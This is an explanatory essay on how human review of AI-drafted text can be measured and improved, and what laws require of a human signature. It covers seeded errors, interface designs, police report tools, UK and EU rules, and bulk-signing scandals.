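true accuracy = (share kept − share of wrong labels kept) ÷ (share of right labels kept − share of wrong labels kept)

For the original model, this gives an accuracy of (0.942 − 0.60) ÷ (0.98 − 0.60), or 90%. Seeding errors can show what share of wrong labels reviewers keep, but the accuracy estimate is sensitive to that share. If reviewers kept 70% of the wrong labels, the same 942 kept labels would mean an accuracy of 86%. If they kept right and wrong labels equally often, the denominator would be zero and the count couldn't be used to estimate the model's accuracy.

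The developer can avoid the formula by having people label a random sample without seeing the AI's answers. With 1,000 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of the true figure. This assumes the people label correctly, and they may not: the median clinician in Levy's study found only 74% of certain terms without suggestions.

Asking more people to check the same pre-filled label has limited value. If three reviewers each independently keep a wrong label 60% of the time, a majority of them will keep it about 65% of the time. This is slightly worse than using one reviewer, because each is more likely to miss the error than to catch it. Keeping only the labels that all three accept works much better, since it keeps just 22% of the wrong labels and 94% of the right ones. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the real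 gain would be smaller.

Developers could also treat unchanged text as unchecked, as preference learning in effect does. The model would then no longer learn to imitate faults that users had missed, but it also wouldn't learn from good drafts that users left unchanged. It would learn only from people's edits, including those that Jeong and colleagues found unsuitable for training.

Learning from edits can also make later approvals less informative. Suppose ten sentences in 100 are faulty. Five have obvious faults, which reviewers fix 90% of the time, and five have subtle ones, which they fix 20% of the time. The final text contains 0.5 obvious faults and four subtle ones. A model that learned to match this text would make 4.5 faults per 100 sentences instead of ten. But most of its faults would be subtle, so the same reviewers would miss 72% of them, up from 45%. If they kept 98% of the sound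 sentences throughout, a sound sentence would go from being 2.2 times as likely to be kept as a faulty one to only 1.4 times as likely, even though the reviewers were reading as carefully as before.

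## Interface rules that have been tested

Asking reviewers to take care isn't enough, because approval can become weaker evidence even when they read as carefully as before. Designers can also change what reviewers have to do before AI text goes out. Most of the rules designers have proposed would work with either an opt-out or an opt-in draft, but each addresses a different failure. For example, requiring the footbridge engineer to look at every sentence won't help if the engineer is persuaded by what the draft says.

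### A written reason for each decision

One rule requires reviewers to write a short reason each time they accept or reject a suggestion. It is meant to keep them from accepting suggestions just because they sound plausible. *Think Before You Accept* tested the rule in a university data science course. Students spent up to 20 minutes drafting a proposal for analyzing educational data, and an AI model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it.

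Four of the eight suggestions were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. A third contained a wrong interpretation of the results the student might get, and the last recommended a structure that doesn't suit a proposal. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while the other 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

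| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 81% | 65% | 1.25 |
| Click and written reason | 86% | 41% | 2.1 |

The small rise in the first column could be chance, but the fall in the second almost certainly isn't. Students who wrote reasons were better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. If they had only been stricter, they would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. On the signal detection measure used earlier for the two footbridge engineers, the distance between sound and flawed suggestions was about 0.5 standard deviations without reasons and 1.3 with them. With these ratios, approval would raise the share of true sentences in the footbridge report from 90% to 91.8% without reasons and to 95% with them.

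Students who didn't accept everything took a median of just under five minutes to make all eight decisions when asked for reasons, and two minutes when not. At that pace, 100 sentences would take the engineer about an hour with reasons and 25 minutes without. Asking for reasons on only the 15 sentences that matter most for safety would take about nine minutes.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a vague remark such as "worth adding", and some repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. One student accepted the fictitious references because "extra evidence always nice". Some reasons for rejecting suggestions were shallow too, and a few students wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. Only 14 students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it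 contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might have kept a fictitious theory that supported their argument.

It isn't clear why such thin reasons helped. Writing takes longer than clicking, and being asked for reasons may make students suspect that something is wrong. The researchers point out that suspicion alone should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. But extra time could explain the whole result, because no group spent the same time writing something else. The activity was also ungraded, and half of the suggestions were flawed, which is far more than a reviewer would normally see.

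The reasons could themselves be useful to the town official. "Pushed it by hand, no movement" shows that the engineer considered the bearing, and another engineer can check it, while "Seems right" shows almost nothing. This works only if the software passes the reasons on and the engineer doesn't get an AI system to write them.

### A separate decision for each item

AI assistants often return a long list of suggestions and then offer to apply them all. A user can accept everything with one reply but has to decide on each suggestion to choose among them. Requiring users to accept or reject each one removes this shortcut, so it might reduce bulk approval.

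In *Think Before You Accept*, requiring students to click on each suggestion made no clear difference to how many accepted everything. Of the 65 students who had to do this, 20 (30.8%) accepted all eight suggestions. Their median time was 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion. In another group, students could accept all, reject all or accept some, and 20 of 62 (32.3%) accepted all. When students had to write reasons, ten of 64 (15.6%) accepted all eight, although the difference from clicking alone was of borderline statistical significance.

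A configuration error in the third group's software limits the comparison. Students who chose to accept some suggestions went on to a second screen, where they could select only one. Their choice to accept some is still valid because they made it before reaching that screen. But we don't know which suggestions they would have picked, so we can't calculate an approval ratio for the batch design. Deciding item by item may have helped the students who didn't accept everything. The groups were also small, and a true difference of 15 percentage points in either direction would fit the data.

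On this evidence, a hundred accept buttons wouldn't make the engineer's approval much more informative, but they would produce a separate record for each sentence, which other rules can use.

### Judging before seeing the draft

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgment while a person is making a decision. Doctors' checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" are examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI recommended replacements, some of which were wrong.

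Some of the 199 participants saw the recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others made their own choice first and could then revise it, saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button, or waited 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these three forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing it immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

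Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing functions can even worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

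Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing questions in AI-assisted writing. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

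People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result for assumptions reversed, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half as high as without questions. Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned participants to the groups in turn, but 60 people finished without questions and only 45 with the questions about assumptions. The experiment therefore gives little support to either kind of question.

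These questions came after the AI had produced its plan. A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing any AI text has something independent to compare it with. Recording a judgment first seemed to protect people judging sad and happy faces, but the writers in Röttger's study left most AI drafts unchanged even after stating their own views.

In an earlier example, a draft that swayed the engineer a third of the time cut the approval ratio from 4.8 to 2.1. If writing down findings beforehand halved the draft's influence, the ratio would be 2.9. The list would also help the engineer catch omissions, which most of the other rules don't address. For example, the engineer could see that the loose handrail was on the list but not in the draft.

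How much effort this adds depends on the job. A bridge inspector takes site notes anyway, so recording a finding for each part of the bridge may add only a few minutes. A doctor who had to write down the main points of a reply before seeing the draft would already have written much of the reply.

### Drafts only on request

Software can also hide the draft until the reviewer asks for it. This is stricter than an ordinary opt-in draft, which the reviewer can see in the side panel from the start. Hiding the draft gives people a chance to think first but doesn't require them to.

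Asking for text may make people more willing to use it. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek, 2023) compared two groups of eight students. Those who had to request text inserted 54% of it in a familiar task and 63% in an unfamiliar one, while those who got suggestions automatically accepted 35% and 41%. However, the first group's tool wrote several sentences at a time, the second group's offered only a few words, and the two tools used different models. With these differences and such small groups, the study can't show that requesting the text caused the higher rates.

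In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) designed a way to request AI help with specific sentences when answering email on a phone. The user taps a sentence in the incoming message, then types a response or picks a suggested one. The AI can later combine these responses into a full reply. A study of 126 people compared this design with manual typing and with AI replies to the whole message. The design still reduced typing, and its replies were more varied than those the AI drafted in full.

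The user therefore decides which points to answer before the AI writes about them. The footbridge engineer could similarly select a photograph, enter "north bearing seized" and ask for a sentence. But in an earlier trial, 17 people typed nothing to guide nearly 80% of the suggestions they used. These writing studies show that people can work this way, but none counted how many planted errors people let through, so they don't show that people approve fewer false sentences.

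### Labels and warnings

A label takes almost no effort to add. The software company Atlassian tested whether a label could counteract "AI polish", its name for the professional finish that AI gives to rough notes. It asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new help site, and it measured success by visits to that site instead of by the number of requests.

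Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second than reviewers of the rough version. They were also less willing to offer criticism, although they spent 62% more time on the review. Spending longer on a review therefore doesn't guarantee a good one, and timestamps could make these reviewers look more careful than they were.

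A third group saw the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. The share of people who thought the proposal was nearly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticize returned to the level for the rough version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish. But for this group it reports only how finished the draft seemed and how willing people were to criticize it, not how many flaws they found. The request for feedback may also explain part of the change.

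This is Atlassian's own study, and the company doesn't report what share of reviewers found each flaw. The participants were commenting on a colleague's proposal, so they had less responsibility for it than someone signing it would. The proposal's polish made little difference to managers or to people over 45, which suggests that a label would help a trainee more than a senior engineer.

General warnings have done less. They made no reliable difference to Röttger's writers. In *Think Before You Accept*, every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but almost a third of those who had to click on each of the eight suggestions still accepted them all. "Early Draft" may work better because it gives the reviewer a task.

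A label can also identify who supposedly wrote the draft. Bedard (2026) registered a trial in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* in which human resources and finance managers would review documents containing deliberate errors. Each manager would be told that the drafts came from an AI tool, a human employee or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 813 managers gave usable responses and that the three groups didn't differ reliably overall.

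The label seemed to matter at companies that already listed AI agents on their organization charts. Their managers monitored the documents 16% less when the supposed author was ALEX-3 than when it was a tool, and they assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm whose staff helped run the trial, reports an 18% drop in errors found but doesn't mention that it applied only to this subgroup. About a quarter of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the same was true of the 813, each label had only about 60 managers from these companies, so the result needs repeating.

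Managers also had to decide whether to request another review. In the comparison group, 98% requested one when it was free but only 45% when it had a cost. An employer who wants a second engineer to check doubtful reports should therefore not charge the first one for asking.

### Evidence beside each claim

Some reviewers are willing to check a sentence but don't because finding the evidence takes too long. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant to shorten that search. Courts are supposed to check the paperwork before ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a claim, but staff may have only a few minutes per case. The researchers examined 100 default judgments that a California court had granted in debt cases and found four that the court should have refused because of serious defects.

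The assistant first extracts passages that bear on a legal requirement, such as the date of the last payment. The software looks for those passages in the original files and discards any it can't find. The assistant then writes its recommendation using the passages that remain. The reviewer can click on each quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, students were 5.6% more accurate (4.9 percentage points) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The results were best where students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Errors fell by 47% for the date of the last payment and by 53% for the balance of the debt.

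The students also approved more selectively with the assistant. Without it, they accepted 81% of the cases that had no serious defect and 21% of those that did, a ratio of 3.9. With it, they accepted 91% and 14%, a ratio of 6.5. They caught a smaller share of the defects with the assistant for two of the seven requirements, but each difference was at most two cases.

Because the other students had no AI, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the quotations. A fairer test of this rule would give all the students the same recommendations and show the quotations to only half. The students were also new to the task and worked with the assistant for only a few hours, while court staff might come to rely on it more over several months.

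Other research gives some reason to think the quotations mattered. Explanations alone often make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A quotation linked to its page meets this condition, but a paragraph about why the AI system is confident usually doesn't.

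For the footbridge, the software could place the photograph of girder four beside the sentence that describes it as cracked, so the engineer could check the sentence in seconds. If a photograph can't show whether the bearing moves, the software should show the engineer's note about pushing it, or state that the claim about the bearing has no source. Showing the evidence can't correct a mistake in the notes or reveal what the draft leaves out, but unlike the other rules tested so far, it may save the reviewer time.

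### Making deletion as easy as acceptance

Rejecting a sentence usually takes more work than leaving it in, especially if the report needs something in its place. Beck's participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type a replacement. A designer could make the effort equal by giving each sentence accept and remove buttons of the same size and not requiring a replacement.

If the engineer deletes a sentence the report needs, the interface could leave a visible entry in its place, such as "north bearing: not confirmed". The engineer could then reject "the bearing is free to move" without driving back to the bridge, and the official would know that someone still has to check the bearing.

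However, people would probably also delete more true sentences. If the rule changed the careful opt-out engineer's approval rates from 98% for true sentences and 60% for false ones to 93% and 50%, the ratio would rise from 1.63 to 1.86, but the report would lose another four or five true sentences to remove one more false one. These rates are invented, so designers would need to test whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

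### Marking text until someone confirms it

Under this rule, AI sentences stay shaded until the engineer confirms them. If the engineer signs before confirming them all, the unconfirmed sentences go to the town still shaded. LessWrong's labelled blocks also show readers which text came from an AI, but the label stays however carefully the author has checked the text, whereas the shading would mean only that nobody has confirmed the sentence yet.

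Suppose the engineer judges half of the footbridge draft, approving 96% of the true sentences and 20% of the false ones, and leaves the other half unread.

| Part of the signed report | True sentences | False sentences | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 43.2 | 1 | 97.7% |
| Still marked | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Whole report, if nothing shows which is which | 88.2 | 6 | 93.6% |

The report contains the same sentences with or without marks, but the marks show the official which 44 deserve more trust and that the other 50 are no more reliable than the raw draft. An opt-in draft would give the official only those 44 and leave out 45 other true sentences.

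This is the best case, because the engineer confirms only sentences they have judged. If they also confirm the unread half by reflex, confirmation no longer shows which sentences were judged. A "confirm all" button would make that easy, and the accept-all result in *Think Before You Accept* suggests that some people would confirm unread sentences even without one. Requiring a written reason for the most important confirmations might discourage them.

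Marking text also doesn't guarantee that the signer will look at it. Some doctors signed dictated notes that still contained the transcriptionists' question marks and blanks. A later reader could at least see from those marks that something was unresolved, which a smooth sentence would not have shown. An experiment would need to test readers as well as reviewers, because an official who sees shading in every report may stop noticing it.

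### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

Seeded errors can measure how well an engineer reviews a draft, whereas the rules so far all try to improve the review. The software would add a few deliberately false sentences to each draft and record whether the engineer removes them. Before the report goes out, the software would reveal the planted sentences and delete any that remain. The firm could then publish the engineer's catch rate, the share of planted errors they found.

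Researchers have used seeded errors mainly to study groups of people, as Anthropic did with its planted dangerous command. Using them routinely to inform readers about a particular signer is a different matter, and the number needed is fairly large. For a margin of ten percentage points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, the standard formula is

number of errors = 1.96² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ 0.10²

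The catch rate isn't known in advance, so the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest answer:

3.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 96

Planting 96 errors, two per report, takes 48 reports. An engineer who signs one report a week would need about 11 months. If they caught 38 of the errors, their catch rate would be 40%, with a range of 30% to 49%.

To calculate an approval ratio, the official also needs to know the share of true sentences that the engineer keeps. Suppose audits show it is 98%. At a catch rate of 30%, the engineer approves 70% of false sentences, so the ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4. At a catch rate of 49%, it is 1.9. In both cases, the engineer's signature adds little evidence that a sentence is true.

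The same margin is less useful for a good reviewer. If a catch rate lies between 80% and 100%, the ratio could be anything from 4.9 upward, so distinguishing a good engineer from an excellent one takes many more planted errors. The firm could reach 96 planted errors sooner by pooling results from several engineers, but it would learn only their average, and it would need more errors in total if some engineers are much better than others.

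A published catch rate would mislead readers unless the firm also published how often engineers delete correct text, since an engineer who deletes everything catches every error. The firm would have to keep updating the planted errors as the AI system's real mistakes become subtler. Some should be omissions, such as leaving out a defect that the engineer recorded on site.

Seeded errors may also keep reviewers attentive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate reviewers as AI becomes more reliable. Planting two errors in a draft with only one real error triples the number to find, and the firm can reward the engineer for finding them. But engineers may resent the test, and some may learn to hunt for planted sentences instead of checking the bridge.

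The firm also has to make sure no planted sentence reaches the town. An engineer with a 40% catch rate would miss 58 of the 96. The software should reveal and remove these before the engineer signs, so that the signed text is the one the town receives.

### Which rule addresses which failure

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each decision | Accepting text because it sounds plausible | In one course, acceptance of flawed suggestions fell from 65% to 41% | About two and a half times as long; many shallow reasons |
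| Separate decision for each item | Approving everything at once | Accept-all about as common as with a batch offer | Reflexive clicks |
| Own judgment first | Being persuaded by the draft, and missing what it omits | Forcing designs helped in 2021; later results mixed | Extra work that people dislike |
| Drafts only on request | Seeing the AI's version before thinking | One of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested; no planted errors in the writing studies | People may readily accept what they asked for |
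| "Early Draft" label | Mistaking polish for finished work | Restored willingness to criticize in a company study | Effect on errors found is unclear |
| Evidence beside each claim | Skipping checks that take too long | Law students were faster and more accurate than without AI | Needs a reliable source; doesn't reveal omissions |
| Deletion as easy as acceptance | Keeping doubtful text to avoid work | Indirect, from Beck's typing requirement | More true text lost |
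| Marks until someone confirms | Readers can't tell checked text from unchecked text | Little tested | Reflexive confirmation |
| Seeded errors and a published catch rate | Nobody knows how well the signer checks | Common in experiments, little tested as a routine measure | About 96 planted errors per reviewer |

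## What laws and institutions require of a human signature

Software companies can ignore all of these interface rules, so the town might prefer a law defining what a signature must mean. Some professions already have such rules. The US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids its members to sign documents not prepared under their direction and control. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. These signatures are supposed to show that the signer exercised judgment. But a rule can require judgment without requiring anyone to keep evidence of it, and AI drafting makes that evidence more important.

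### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells police departments an AI tool called Draft One that turns the audio of an incident into a written report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that the officer first sees a preview and chooses whether to insert or discard it. Once inserted, the text stays in the report unless the officer deletes it. By default, the tool is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, but a department can change that.

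Where the recording lacks a necessary fact, the draft contains a bracketed prompt beginning "INSERT", and the software won't submit a report that still contains one. Such a block would have stopped the doctors who signed dictated notes with the transcriptionists' question marks still in them. However, an officer can delete a prompt without supplying the fact, and the block doesn't detect false sentences that read smoothly.

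Departments can also turn on two other safeguards. One inserts absurd errors in the draft, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must remove before copying or submitting the text. Anyone who skims the draft will notice the squirrels but may miss that it has the wrong man holding the knife, so removing these errors is much weaker evidence of careful review than catching the subtler ones researchers use.

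The other safeguard requires the officer to change 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. At 20%, an officer with an accurate 400-word draft still has to change 80 words. Moving words counts as changing them, so the officer could meet the requirement by moving a paragraph. A false sentence can remain after these edits, as it did when doctors in Biro's study edited a draft but still sent the error.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can reword the statement. The software logs this step as signing a "liability disclosure", a fair description because the typed name shows who is accountable for the report but not whether they read it.

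### Keeping the AI's first draft

EFF, a digital rights organization, investigated Draft One in July 2025 and found that it didn't save its drafts. After an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices.

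Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, combines the work of two parties. The reply seems right, because the officer was supposed to check the AI's draft, whereas wording that an officer types and abandons is part of working out what to say.

California now requires police to keep it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025, and Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls it the first US state law to make officers disclose such use of AI. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has three main requirements:

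- The report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer's signature must verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

The law therefore requires the signer to vouch that they reviewed the document and that it is true. It doesn't require a record of each edit or of how long the review took.

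Axon announced a setting that keeps the original draft, but it is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. Another option deletes the draft when the department deletes the footage. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than footage.

Comparing the AI's first draft with the final police report can show what the officer added or changed. Suppose the report says that a driver agreed to a search. EFF worries that the AI may mistake a "yeah" that only meant "I'm listening" for agreement. If the sentence wasn't in the draft, the officer added it, and it is clearly the officer's own claim. If the draft said that the driver gave no answer, a defense lawyer knows to ask about the change. If the sentence was already in the draft, the comparison shows only that the officer left it in.

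The draft is most useful for showing what changed. Most of the information in the careful footbridge engineer's review came from deletions, which nobody can see in the final report alone.

A police department could learn more because it has the recording. It could check a sample of drafts against the audio, then count how many of the AI's errors each officer left in and how many accurate sentences they removed. The resulting approval ratio would be based on real errors instead of planted ones, though it would again take about 100 errors per officer. SB 524 makes such an audit possible but doesn't require one.

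The comparison would still miss some of what the officer contributed. Officers can dictate extra details before Draft One writes the report, and the software doesn't keep what they said, so a sentence in the first draft may be the officer's own account in the AI's words. SB 524 also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to hold an AI error against the officer who corrected it.

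### When human involvement counts as meaningful in the UK

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing them a loan or a benefit, counts as solely automated unless a person played a meaningful part in making it. The organization must tell the person affected about any solely automated decision and let them contest it, argue their side and get a human to intervene. These changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

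Those particular duties don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so an organization has a reason to claim that an employee made the decision, even if the employee only clicked a button. A signature given without meaningful review could deprive someone of the right to challenge the result.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires organizations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and it lets a government minister specify what does or doesn't count. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to alter the outcome. This applies to every decision, so checking a few at random is not enough. The organization should also record how the human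 was involved.

These criteria require judgment as well as a signature, so an employee who approves everything unread would fail them. That partly answers EPIC, a US privacy group, which objected that the guidance leaves a "massive loophole" where a person acts solely on the machine's conclusion. But the loophole remains in practice if the required record shows only that an employee approved the decision.

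The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An opt-out draft that nobody read would seem to count as a human decision under that test, because somebody could have changed it.

The regulator's guidance isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. There is little evidence about how well people review automated decisions. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These self-reports don't show how well people checked, and Anthropic's testers could also have said they checked every command.

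Regulators have an easier case when no human took part in the decision. In October 2026, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine over drivers' accounts that Uber's software had deactivated automatically. Uber has appealed. To win a case about an employee who approved such deactivations without reviewing them, a regulator would have to show what the employee did or didn't consider.

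### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. Software that drafts bridge reports or emails may well fall outside this category. The current text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

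None of this applies yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Awareness is a weak requirement, since an on-screen warning might satisfy it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, fear that developers will settle for such warnings, and argue that the law should require measures that make over-reliance less likely. They also point out that the law places the explicit duty on the developer, while the employer controls workload and training. If an employer allows an engineer ten minutes for a 40-minute review, a well-designed screen won't help.

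Automation bias would also be difficult to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that a single decision will rarely be enough evidence, because anyone can make one mistake without relying too much on a machine. They suggest that experts could examine records of many decisions, including time stamps that point to lapses of attention.

They also note that a developer worried about breaking the rule may encourage reviewers to reject too much. Wrong rejections can harm people too, for example if a reviewer overrules a correct finding that someone qualifies for a benefit.

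None of SB 524, the UK Act, the regulator's draft guidance or Article 14 mentions defaults or limits how hard it can be to reject the AI's output. Article 14 requires that people can override a system, but it doesn't specify how easy that must be. An interface that lets people accept a result with one click but requires a page of reasons to reject it might comply, unless a court found that it made oversight ineffective. *Planet49* covers a default, but only for consent to cookies.

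Article 14 comes closest to setting a rule on defaults in its treatment of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is in effect an opt-in rule, because an unreviewed match may not be used. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

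### Affidavits and insurance denials signed in bulk

Around 2010, when American lenders were foreclosing on large numbers of homes, many states required them to go to court with an affidavit from someone who had personal knowledge of the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he worked 160 hours a month and did nothing else, he had about 58 seconds for each. He admitted that he hadn't verified much of what he was swearing to. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

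Lenders tended to describe the problem as technical, since most borrowers were behind on their payments. Many of the affidavits may well have been accurate. But the courts had asked for a witness who knew the facts, and a signer who hasn't checked a figure provides no evidence that anyone has, even if the figure is correct.

In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Its terms covered signers' working conditions as well as the wording of the oath. They required people who sign affidavits to have reviewed the records behind them, barred payments that reward speed over care, and required regular checks of samples.

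In a later case, software prepared the decisions. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses on Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor handled roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even signing full time, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

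Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the care. If the software only applies a simple list, a doctor may add little to its accuracy, but then the insurer shouldn't present the denial as a doctor's medical judgment.

No single affidavit or denial would have revealed either practice, because each one carried a normal signature. Stephan's workload came out when opposing lawyers questioned him under oath, and Cigna's timings came from internal records that reporters obtained. The town official can't do the same calculation from one bridge report. It requires counting approvals across many documents, which software can do easily.

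| Record | What it could reveal | Whether Draft One keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Time between draft and signature | The signer had no time to read | Its logs show when both happened |
| Number of drafts per person | An impossible workload | A usage report covers all users |
| Whether the signer opened the evidence | The signer never checked the source | Activity logs show access to evidence |
| The AI's original draft | What the signer changed | Optional, off by default |
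| Each edited version | When and how the text changed | No |

The entries on timing and access come from EFF, and the others from Axon. A signer who knows that review time is recorded can inflate it by leaving the document open during lunch. The number of documents signed is harder to disguise, because the working day limits how much time a signer can spend on each one.

### Does liability make people read?

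Supporters of holding signers responsible argue that people read more carefully when they must answer for mistakes. An experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 2000, supports them. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid, and those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on it. Laux and Ruschemeier also list accountability among the factors that affect automation bias.

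Critics reply that the signer may take the blame for a fault they had no real chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. This might happen with Draft One, where by default users in a newly created role can generate a report from a transcript but can't watch or listen to the recording. An officer with these permissions can compare the draft with the transcript and their own memory, but can't check whether the transcript is right.

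A small calculation suggests when liability will work. For a signer who cares only about their own costs, reading is worthwhile if

chance of a fault that others will discover × chance that reading catches it × penalty > cost of reading

Suppose a draft has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would bring the signer a $20,000 penalty, and reading it costs $50 of the signer's time. If reading would catch half of such faults, it saves an average of $100 in penalties and is worth the time. If it would catch only a tenth, it saves $20, and the signer is better off signing without reading. Raising the penalty to $100,000 would make reading worthwhile again, but nine in ten faults would still get through. Putting the photograph beside the sentence could help the signer catch more of them than the larger penalty would.

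The court decisions that AI systems sometimes invent should be an easy case for liability when they appear in filings, because a lawyer can catch one by looking it up and the opposing side has every reason to check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Newspapers around the world covered the story.

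By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of such filings and was growing by several a day. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case. Only one had used ChatGPT to find the citations, but the other two had put their names to filings without checking them.

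This doesn't prove that sanctions have failed, because far more people were using AI by 2025, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases. Many of the filings also came from people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of the sanctions. We could tell whether lawyers had become more careful if we knew what share of AI-assisted filings contained false citations each year, but we can't work that out from a list of the ones that courts caught. The cases do show that heavy publicity and a clear duty to check were not enough to stop people from filing false citations, even though these take only a minute to find.

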